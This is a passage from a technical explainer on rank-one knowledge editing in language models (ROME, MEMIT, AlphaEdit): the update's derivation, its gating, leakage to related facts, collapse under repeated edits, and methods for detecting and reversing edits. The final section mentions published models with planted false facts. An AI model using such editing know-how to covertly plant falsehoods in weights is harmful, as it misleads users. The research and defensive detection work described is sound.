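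The last token is not always the important one. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the word "Mitsubishi" mattered and "Electric" hardly did. Adding noise can also produce activations that never occur in normal use. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) avoided this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* by replacing the subject with another real one. They studied Mamba, a language model with neither attention nor MLP layers, and again found that early and middle layers mattered most at the subject's last token. ROME also worked on Mamba in each of the three projection matrices they tried.

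Causal tracing is less useful for choosing a layer than these results suggest. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that, across several models, datasets and editing methods, an edit's success is essentially unrelated to where causal tracing locates the fact. This makes sense because ROME needs a layer whose input identifies the subject and whose output can still influence the answer, but it doesn't have to find and erase the old fact.

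However, some locations are worse than others. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the attention weights at a late layer instead, the model learned to complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Rome". But when they asked what the Eiffel Tower was, its output still described a symbol of France, while the output of the model edited with ROME described the symbol of Rome.

### The key and the value

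The key k\* is the input to the down-projection at the last token of the subject's name. This vector varies with the preceding words, so Meng and colleagues average it over about twenty texts, each with five or ten random tokens before the name. Using the name alone lowered ROME's overall score on their main benchmark from 89.2 to 86.1, while lengthening the random texts made almost no difference.

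To find the value v\*, they freeze the weights and treat the MLP's output at that token as a vector they can set freely. Gradient descent then adjusts the vector, for at most 20 steps, to minimise the sum of two terms:

- the average of −ln p(new answer) over prompts about the fact, with random text in front
- the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the vector, on the prompt "[subject] is a".

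The difference v\* − Wk\* is in effect a steering vector that works at one token of one subject's name.

The second term penalizes vectors that change what kind of thing the subject is. It is included because the gate responds to the subject regardless of what the sentence says about it. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model processes the name before the rest of the sentence, so the edited layer adds the same vector at the name whether the sentence is about the tower's location, height or architect. Later layers have to apply the new information only where it is relevant.

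The penalty doesn't always work. In one test, the researchers changed the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft. The edited GPT-2 XL then wrote that Microsoft had used *Sonic Drift 2* for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

### Solving for the weight change

The new matrix Ŵ must give v\* for k\* and should otherwise keep the old pairs as accurate as possible. This is a least-squares problem with one constraint:

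minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*.

The standard method introduces a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers, one for each number in the output, and looks for the point where the derivative of

½‖ŴK − V‖² − Λᵀ(Ŵk\* − v\*)

with respect to Ŵ is zero. That gives

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ.

Suppose the original W was already the best memory for the old pairs, so WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Subtracting this equation and writing C for KKᵀ leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ. Since C is symmetric, and assuming it has an inverse,

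Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.

Multiplying both sides by k\* and requiring the result to be v\* gives the remaining unknown:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The old values V, which are unknown, have dropped out of the formula. The old keys appear only in C. Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 inputs to the layer, collected at every token of a sample of Wikipedia articles, not just at names. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which extends ROME to many facts at once, states the estimate's assumption that the stored keys resemble a random sample of the layer's inputs. C can be a sum or an average, because multiplying it by a constant leaves the update unchanged.

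The assumption that W was already the best possible memory is harder to justify, since W came from ordinary training on text. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula without it in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*. Among all weight changes Δ for which Δk\* = v\* − Wk\*, they choose the one with the smallest ‖ΔK‖², the total squared change in the layer's outputs on the old keys. This supports only the more modest claim that the edit disturbs the old outputs as little as possible, whether or not they were right.

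Neither derivation limits the rank of the change. The solution has rank one because there is only one constraint. Each row of Δ must have a given dot product with k\* while changing the old outputs as little as possible. The problem is the same for every row apart from a scale factor, so each row is a multiple of C⁻¹k\*. For one key, allowing more directions would not reduce the total change to the old outputs at this layer.

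Bau and colleagues point out that the read direction also doesn't depend on the new value. An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris has the same read direction as one that moves it to Rome, but a different write direction.

### The gate on other keys

For any other key k, the edited layer outputs

Ŵk = Wk + g(k)(v\* − Wk\*), where g(k) = (C⁻¹k\*)·k / (C⁻¹k\*)·k\*.

The gate g(k) is the fraction of the edit that k receives. It is 1 at k\*, and ideally it would be 0 for every other subject.

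For example, suppose C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so that in ordinary text the first number in the layer's input has a mean square of 4 and the second a mean square of 1. If k\* = (1, 1), then C⁻¹k\* = (¼, 1), and its dot product with k\* is 1.25. Without C, the read direction would be k\* divided by 2, which makes the gate 1 at k\*.

| Key | Gate with C | Gate without C |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited subject | 1 | 1 |
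| (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| (4, −1) | 0 | 1.5 |

With C, the gate depends mainly on the second number, because large values of the first are common and do little to identify the subject the model is reading. This protects inputs that lie mostly along the common direction. For example, the key (4, −1) would receive one and a half times the full edit without C, but receives none with it. However, more of the edit leaks along the rare direction, where the gate on (0, 1) rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

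Using C helps on average, by construction. If C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary inputs, the average squared gate over those inputs is 1/(k\*·C⁻¹k\*), the lowest possible for any read direction with a gate of 1 at k\*. In the example, it is 0.8 with C and 1.25 without.

An average squared gate of 0.8 would be useless in practice, but real layers have far more dimensions. For a key drawn at random from the inputs used to estimate C, the expected value of k·C⁻¹k equals the number of dimensions. The down-projection in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 input dimensions, so if k\* is typical, the average squared gate is around 1/6,400 and an ordinary input receives roughly 1% of the edit. A linear gate can thus be very selective on average, even though it has no threshold. We can infer little from this average about leakage to the subjects most similar to the edited one, which the next section discusses.

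### When the gate misses its own subject

The gate should also stay close to 1 when the same subject appears in a different sentence, but C can move it further from 1. Suppose a new wording changes the key in the example from (1, 1) to (1, 1.2). The gate changes by 0.16 with C and by 0.1 without it. If the new key is (1.2, 1) instead, the gate changes by 0.04 with C and by 0.1 without it. So C makes the edit more sensitive to variation along rare directions and less sensitive along common ones.

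Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, argue that using C does more harm than good, at least for a related method that edits several facts about one subject together. They compared statements, questions and instructions about the same subject in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The keys had cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92, but changing the wording shifted the edit's contribution to the output by an average distance of 26.1, compared with 17.4 when they replaced C with the identity matrix. When they added random noise to the edited value, the model often failed to give the new answer once the noise exceeded about 23.3.

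The comparison with random noise is rough, because a change in the gate moves the output along the write direction rather than in a random direction. Still, the drop from 26.1 to 17.4 suggests that much of the variation in wording in this setting lay along rare directions.

Liu and colleagues also argue that C is unnecessary, because keys for different subjects are already almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.04. Without C, the gate on another key is its cosine with k\* multiplied by its length relative to k\*. A cosine of 0.04 therefore gives a gate of 0.04 if the two keys are equally long, but 0.4 if the other key is ten times as long. Their measurement also covers only subjects' names, while the gate acts at every token, so it shows that a model can separate most names without C but not that the edit leaves ordinary text unaffected.

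*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that when ROME is applied to later layers, the edit still works on the original prompt but generalises much less well to rephrased prompts. The paper attributes this to greater sensitivity to changes in the subject's key.

Translation is a harder test than rephrasing. Verma and colleagues took subjects edited in English in Llama-3.1-8B and computed the gate using the key for each subject's name in another language.

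| Language of the prompt | Gate | Gate after aligning the languages |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 | 0.858 |
| Chinese | 0.086 | 0.579 |
| Hindi | 0.025 | 0.618 |
| Urdu | 0.015 | 0.517 |

In Hindi and Urdu, the layer applies almost none of the edit. The read direction picks out a pattern of activation, and a model may have quite different patterns for the same subject. The last column shows the gates after Verma and colleagues fine-tuned the model to give a subject similar activations in different languages.

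Opening the gate did not reliably make the edits work. The model preferred the new answer on 61% of German prompts, down from 73%, and on 59% of Urdu prompts, up from 47%. The vector that the English edit writes was mostly perpendicular to the one that a separate edit in the other language would add, which may be one reason. But these success rates are hard to interpret, because ROME succeeded on only 51% of prompts even in English. The gates are more informative because they are computed directly from the weights and activations.

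### Results on CounterFact

To test whether ROME changes one subject and leaves similar ones alone, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements that a model initially considers unlikely. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Each record includes three kinds of test:

- **Efficacy:** whether the edited model gives "Glasgow" a higher probability than "Ankara" on the prompt used for the edit.
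- **Paraphrase:** whether it does so on two other wordings, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in".
- **Neighbourhood:** whether it still prefers "Ankara" for other organisations based there, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, on ten prompts.

Checking facts about similar subjects is a much harder test of an edit than checking random facts. zsRE, an older benchmark, checks only one random unrelated fact after each edit, so it could not detect damage to similar subjects. Every method scored between 23% and 25% on that check, as did the unedited model.

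"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (2022) compared ROME with two kinds of fine-tuning on a single layer's down-projection, one unrestricted and one that limited how far each weight could move. It also tested Knowledge Editor (KE) and MEND, which train a second network to predict the weight changes. The models were small and weak by current standards.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
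|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning with a limit | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | KE | 84.3% | 75.4% | 30.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J | No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
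| GPT-J | Fine-tuning with a limit | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-J | MEND | 97.4% | 53.6% | 53.9% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Unrestricted fine-tuning taught the model the new fact but damaged its answers about neighbouring subjects, especially in GPT-J. Limiting the weight changes protected most of those answers, but the model then often failed when the new fact was tested with different wording. ROME did well on both tests, with neighbourhood scores only 3 to 4 points below those of the unedited models.

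These scores measure only which of two answers is more probable, not by how much. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability after a ROME edit exceeded the old one's by an average of 98 percentage points on the original prompt, but by only 63 on paraphrases.

The generated text shows the same differences. After an edit stating that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, text from the models edited with KE and MEND also placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in medicine. Text from the model edited with ROME placed Millikan in astronomy, much as the original model's text had. Fifteen volunteers compared passages generated after 50 edits. They were 1.8 times as likely to judge ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than text from fine-tuning with a limit, but tended to find ROME's text less fluent.

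### The gate and the number of directions

A constant shift along ROME's write direction would push every subject, including Gazi University and the Turkish Red Crescent, equally far towards Glasgow. ROME also writes in only one direction, so its selectivity at the layer comes entirely from the gate.

The other methods in the table support this, though less directly. KE predicts rank-one weight changes, and MEND works from a rank-one decomposition of the gradient, yet both scored poorly on neighbours. Versions trained on CounterFact did worse, at 6.9% for KE and 5.5% for MEND. Fine-tuning, which could change its matrix in many directions, was also less selective than ROME. But the methods differ in which layers they edit and how they find the change, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the gate.

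ROME also uses off-target inputs, which are absent when the baselines are fine-tuned on one statement about Gazi University. The fine-tuning gradient may even push the model towards answering "Glasgow" for every organisation, because each token in the prompt contributes to it, including words such as "headquarters" that also appear in prompts about the neighbours. ROME includes off-target inputs through C, which it uses to minimise the change in the layer's output over a sample of Wikipedia. This has much the same purpose as the penalty that kept bad medical advice narrow.

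An experiment on a model the size of GPT-2 small comes closer to isolating the gate's effect. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) made one token promote another by rewriting a single spare unit in an MLP. Like a rank-one update, the unit reads in one direction and writes in one direction, but its activation function makes the gate nonlinear. Oskin counted an edit as a success if it raised the target token into the top ten after the chosen token, did not promote it elsewhere, and increased the loss on other text by less than 10%. With the ordinary gate, 25% of edits succeeded. Subtracting a threshold to keep the unit almost inactive elsewhere raised the success rate to 75% without adding directions.

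## Where does a rank-one factual edit leak, and how many facts fit?

ROME's gate opens when the edited subject's name appears, regardless of what the text is about. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts are about other subjects and never mention the edited one, so they don't test what happens when the gate is fully open. Tests that mention the edited subject show much more damage.

### Other facts about the same subject

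*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 4,000 edits with questions about related facts. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should still name the same mother. The researchers kept only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL correctly answered only 37.6% of the questions about the subject's other, unaffected properties. The penalty that ROME applies on the prompt "[subject] is a" evidently doesn't protect most of them. MEND, which has no key of this kind, did slightly worse at 34.4%, so edits without a key cause this damage too.

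Editing the same subject twice can erase the first edit. Suppose one edit gives a basketball player a new team, using the value v₁, and a second gives him a new citizenship, using v₂. Both use nearly the same key k\*, so the second edit sets the layer's output at k\* to v₂, replacing v₁. The first fact survives only if v₂ also conveys it, and the search for v₂ doesn't optimize for that. Extra directions would not help, because a linear layer has only one output for each input. A single value that conveys both facts might work, but the method would have to optimize it for both facts together.

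In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested this on a new dataset with an average of 4.9 facts per subject, compared with 1.1 in CounterFact. They edited pairs of facts in GPT-J with MEMIT, ROME's successor. When the two facts shared a subject, the cosine between their keys was close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed. In longer sequences of edits with ROME, MEMIT or a related method, the first edit also did much worse if the last one was about the same subject. Three other methods were barely affected, but they were less effective to begin with.

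### Other subjects in the same text

An edit can also affect other subjects through attention. Once a text has mentioned the edited subject, the residual stream at that name contains the vector the edit wrote, and every later token can attend to it.

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, tested this with CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement before each neighbourhood prompt. For example, one prompt is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table shows how often the model still gave the right answer (here, French) a higher probability than the edited one (English).

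| Model | Method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | No edit | 78% | 52% |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning with a limit | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 76% | 14% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77% | 32% |
| GPT-J | No edit | 83% | 63% |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning with a limit | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 79% | 33% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

Even the unedited GPT-J loses 20 points, because the added sentence contains the word "English" and language models tend to repeat recent words. ROME loses 46 points, so only part of its drop comes from editing. Fine-tuning with a limit does best among the edited models here, despite its poor paraphrase scores.

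Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call this the problem of "loud facts". After they used ROME to change the Louvre's location to Rome in GPT-2 medium, mentioning the Louvre first led the model to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The mention also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican". This fits the way ROME chooses its vector, since it searches for one that makes "Rome" likely on the edited prompt without testing the effect on a later sentence about someone else.

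### Reverse statements and other consequences

ROME's edits can also change too little. Meng and colleagues note that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the reverse statement, so changing both takes two edits. The first edit's gate responds to "Space Needle", but in the prompt "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", that name is the answer and isn't in the text yet. The second rank-one update therefore needs a key for "Seattle" and its own value.

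RippleEdits also tests whether an edited model correctly answers questions about facts that the edit implies. The table shows accuracy on GPT-2 XL, with examples based on an edit that gives Prince a new sibling.

| Test | Example | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | The new sibling's sibling is Prince | 26.5% | 29.0% | 39.1% |
| Two steps, starting from the subject | The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9% | 35.3% | 17.0% |
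| Two steps, passing through the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% | 39.1% | 13.6% |

The question in the last row doesn't name Prince, who founded the label, so ROME's gate has no name to respond to. ROME still did just as well there as in the row above, where the question does name him, so a closed gate is at most part of the explanation.

Many failures were new errors rather than the model's original answers. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 questions that LLaMA-7B got wrong after ROME edits. The model gave its original answer in only 20.5% of cases. In 45% it evaded the question with a response such as "unknown", and in the rest it gave another wrong answer or unrelated text.

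Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than editing the weights, beating ROME by an average of 29 points across the benchmark on LLaMA-7B. The model could evidently work out many of the consequences when the fact was in the prompt, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in how the edit supplies the fact. *ChainEdit* (2025) still describes logical consequences as the most challenging category.

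### How many facts one matrix can hold

By the earlier rank calculation, N factual edits with independent keys and independent value changes need a weight change of rank N, so a single-direction change cannot make even two such edits.

A full matrix can hold many more facts. The down-projection in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 inputs and 1,600 outputs. A weight change can map up to 6,400 linearly independent keys to any chosen values, and its rank is at most 1,600 because each value has only 1,600 numbers. But 6,400 exact edits would determine every weight, leaving nothing of the original matrix. The practical limit depends on how much the edits interfere with one another and with everything else the matrix does.

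Edits made one at a time can interfere with each other even when there are only two. Suppose the keys are k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), C is the identity matrix, and the two edits should change the outputs at k₁ and k₂ by r₁ and r₂ respectively. The first edit also changes the output at k₂ by 0.6r₁, so the second has to add r₂ − 0.6r₁ there. This adds 0.6(r₂ − 0.6r₁) at k₁. After both edits, the output at k₂ has changed by r₂, as intended, but the output at k₁ has changed by 0.64r₁ + 0.6r₂ instead of r₁.

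Real keys overlap much less than this. The average squared gate estimated earlier for GPT-2 XL was about 1/6,400. If the edits' write directions are unrelated and equally long, N edits should add interference with an average squared length N/6,400 times that of one edit. A hundred edits would then add little interference, but after 6,400 it would be as large as an edit. Interference is probably larger for names, which resemble each other more than they resemble random tokens.

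### Solving for many facts at once

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* introduced MEMIT in 2022 to avoid interference between new facts by solving for them together. Let the columns of K₁ be the new keys and the columns of R the wanted changes in output. Minimising the squared error over old and new pairs together gives

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

Here C₀ is λ times the average of kkᵀ over ordinary inputs, and λ, typically 15,000, sets how much the old pairs count. For N facts, K₁ has N columns, so Δ has rank at most N. In the two-key example, the edit stores both facts exactly if C₀ is negligible.

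When C₀ is not negligible, MEMIT balances storing the new fact against preserving old ones. A single edit with key k achieves only a fraction s/(1 + s) of the intended change, where s = k·C₀⁻¹k. GPT-J's down-projection has 16,384 inputs, so s is about 16,384/15,000, or 1.1, for a key typical of ordinary text, and the edit has about half its intended strength. Names are presumably less typical, which would make s larger.

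MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the change needed in the residual stream after layer 8. The target for layer 3 is a sixth of that change, the target for layer 4 is a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8, where the target is all that remains. MEMIT measures the gap again after editing each layer, so later layers can make up for earlier shortfalls.

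The researchers tested the method by adding 10,000 real facts from zsRE to GPT-J.

| Method | New facts | New facts, reworded | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| MEND | 19.4% | 18.6% | 22.4% |
| ROME, one edit after another | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

MEMIT used many directions to succeed here. GPT-J's down-projection has only 4,096 outputs, so with 10,000 facts each of the six updates could reach full rank. The zsRE check on unrelated facts is weak, but ROME's score of 0.9% on it shows that the model had largely stopped working.

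### Collapse under repeated edits

Studies from 2024 found that far fewer edits could ruin a model. Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Dual Facets*, edited LLaMA-2-7B one fact at a time and tracked its average score on eight general benchmarks. With ROME, the average barely changed after ten edits, from 32.7 to 32.6, but it fell to 26.8 after twenty and 18.3 after a hundred. The model still learned the latest fact 93% of the time, but it recalled only 52% of the facts edited so far. MEMIT, which loses its main advantage when facts are edited one at a time, lowered the average to 3.1.

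A hundred edits should cause little interference by the estimate above, so something else was probably going wrong. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced ROME's sudden collapses to its code. Certain single edits, which they call disabling edits, produced enormous weight changes and left the model repeating one word. The formula should use the averaged key k\* throughout, but the code used it only for the read direction and used the key from the plain prompt, k°, elsewhere:

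Δ = (v\* − Wk°)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)·k°).

If the two keys differ enough, the denominator can be close to zero. In the previous section's example, k\* = (1, 1) and C⁻¹k\* = (¼, 1), so the denominator should be 1.25. With k° = (1.2, −0.2), it is 0.1. The gate is then 1 on the plain prompt but 12.5 on the averaged key, and every other input also gets 12.5 times its intended share of the write vector.

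Gupta and colleagues repaired the code by using k\* everywhere. They then made 5,000 edits to GPT-J in sequence with each version.

| Version | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 62.4% | 59.1% | 52.1% |
| Repaired code | 97.9% | 96.2% | 59.5% |

The repair stopped the sudden collapses but not the gradual damage. The repaired code's neighbourhood score was 80.6% when each edit started from a fresh model, but 59.5% when edits accumulated in one model, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The error may also explain part of ROME's failure on 10,000 facts, since that test came before the repair. It doesn't obviously explain MEMIT's collapse, because MEMIT uses a different formula.

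Repeated edits also increase the edited matrix's norm, a measure of its size. In *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that the L1 norm grew by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, while fine-tuning changed the norm of the layers they checked by at most 0.27%. When they limited each edit to the most important entries of its value vector, the models kept over 70% of their general abilities.

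### Representation shattering

Even one edit can do widespread damage if the model represents many entities as parts of one structure. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on 2,048 invented entities arranged in three separate rings. The training text described which entities were up to four steps apart, and the model's activations also formed rings. They then used ROME to replace one correct neighbour with a different entity. Accuracy on other facts fell by about 2 points when the replacement was one step from the correct entity, 67 points at two steps and 75 at three.

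The distortion, measured by comparing the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit, was strongly correlated with the loss of accuracy (r² = 0.905). On average, the change in distances was 1.8 times the size of the original distances for one-step edits and about 28 times for four-step edits. Shuffling the entities could not raise this ratio above 1.4, so the distances themselves must have grown. A write vector leaking onto many entities by different amounts would have this effect, and a small model may have little room to keep the entities' keys apart.

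Nishi and colleagues found a milder version in Llama 3 8B Instruct, which represents the months of the year as a ring. They used MEMIT to edit 36 false statements about the order of the months into the model, each off by one to three months. Larger errors distorted the ring more and reduced the model's score on a general reasoning benchmark. This test is harsh because all 36 edits contradict the same calendar.

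### Protecting existing keys

AlphaEdit (Fang et al., 2025) is designed to prevent leakage by choosing read directions at right angles to the keys it should protect. It multiplies each update by a projection matrix P for which PK₀ = 0, where the columns of K₀ are the protected keys. For example, suppose the third number is zero in every protected key and the new key is (1, 1, 1). P then keeps only the third number, which gives the read direction (0, 0, 1). The gate is 1 on the new key and exactly 0 on every protected key, however many edits follow.

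*BetaEdit* (2026) points out that in real models the old keys typically span the whole space, so the only vector at right angles to all of them is zero. AlphaEdit therefore uses directions in which the old keys are small. In the example, an old key whose third number is 0.05 receives 5% of the edit, and these leaks can add up. On Llama 3 8B, *BetaEdit* found that AlphaEdit's leakage grew with the number of edits and often exceeded MEMIT's. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) also treats the guarantee as valid only when the null space, the set of directions that P keeps, is exact.

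*SUIT* (2025) tries to make the key more selective. It separates entity-specific features from those that respond similarly to many entities, and computes the update from the entity-specific features. This could reduce leakage to other subjects, but two facts about one subject would still share a key.

AlphaEdit lasts much longer than ROME, but recent studies disagree about how long. The original experiments found little change in general abilities after 3,000 edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) continued to 10,000 edits and found a decline from around 5,000, but no catastrophic collapse. GPT-J held up particularly well. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) also made 10,000 edits, in batches of 100, but found that general abilities collapsed in Llama 3. The matrix's strongest singular directions had rotated until their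 similarity to the originals was below 0.3. The choice of model may account for much of the disagreement.

Spreading edits across layers may allow more of them to be made in sequence. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts. In examples from a run of 20,000 edits on Llama 3 8B, the edited model still produced fluent text and recalled both early and recent facts, while models edited with AlphaEdit and other methods often lost early facts or produced broken output. These selected examples don't show how often each method fails. Most of this evidence also comes from models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and it is unclear how many edits much larger models would tolerate.

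### Finding and undoing an edit

A rank-one edit can be easy to find in the weights. Anyone with a copy of the original model could subtract the old matrix from the new one and recover both directions of the edit. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed that the edited weights alone can be enough to find the edit, which matters if someone has published a model with a false fact planted in it.

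Every row of a rank-one matrix is a multiple of the same vector, so any two nonzero rows point in the same or opposite directions. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, over 80% of the rows in ROME's updates pointed in the same direction. Adding an update therefore made the rows of the edited matrix far more alike, and this similarity could be used to identify the edited layer. In Llama 3, about half the rows pointed in each direction, and row similarity didn't identify the edited layer.

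The researchers also recovered the planted answer by training one layer of the model to output it when given a fixed, meaningless prompt and an edited matrix. After training on 600 edited matrices, the model output the correct answer for new edits 99% of the time on GPT-2 XL, 96% on Llama 3 8B and 91% on Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy was at least 87% for kinds of fact absent from training.

To undo an edit, Youssef and colleagues removed the strongest singular components of the edited matrix, without using the original weights or any information about the edit. In GPT-2 XL, the top component was almost identical to the edit (cosine similarity 0.98), and removing it alone restored the original next token on 87% of the edited prompts. The next table gives the best result for each model after removing up to 15 components.

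| Model | Original output restored | Components removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 94.5% | 11 |
| GPT-J | 80.0% | 14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.9% | 10 |

This works because ROME's write vector is so large that the edit ranks among the strongest components of the matrix. AlphaEdit's changes are less prominent. The same tracing method recovered the edited answers less than 3% of the time. On Llama 3 8B, the best reversal removed 2,162 components from each edited matrix and restored only 64% of outputs.
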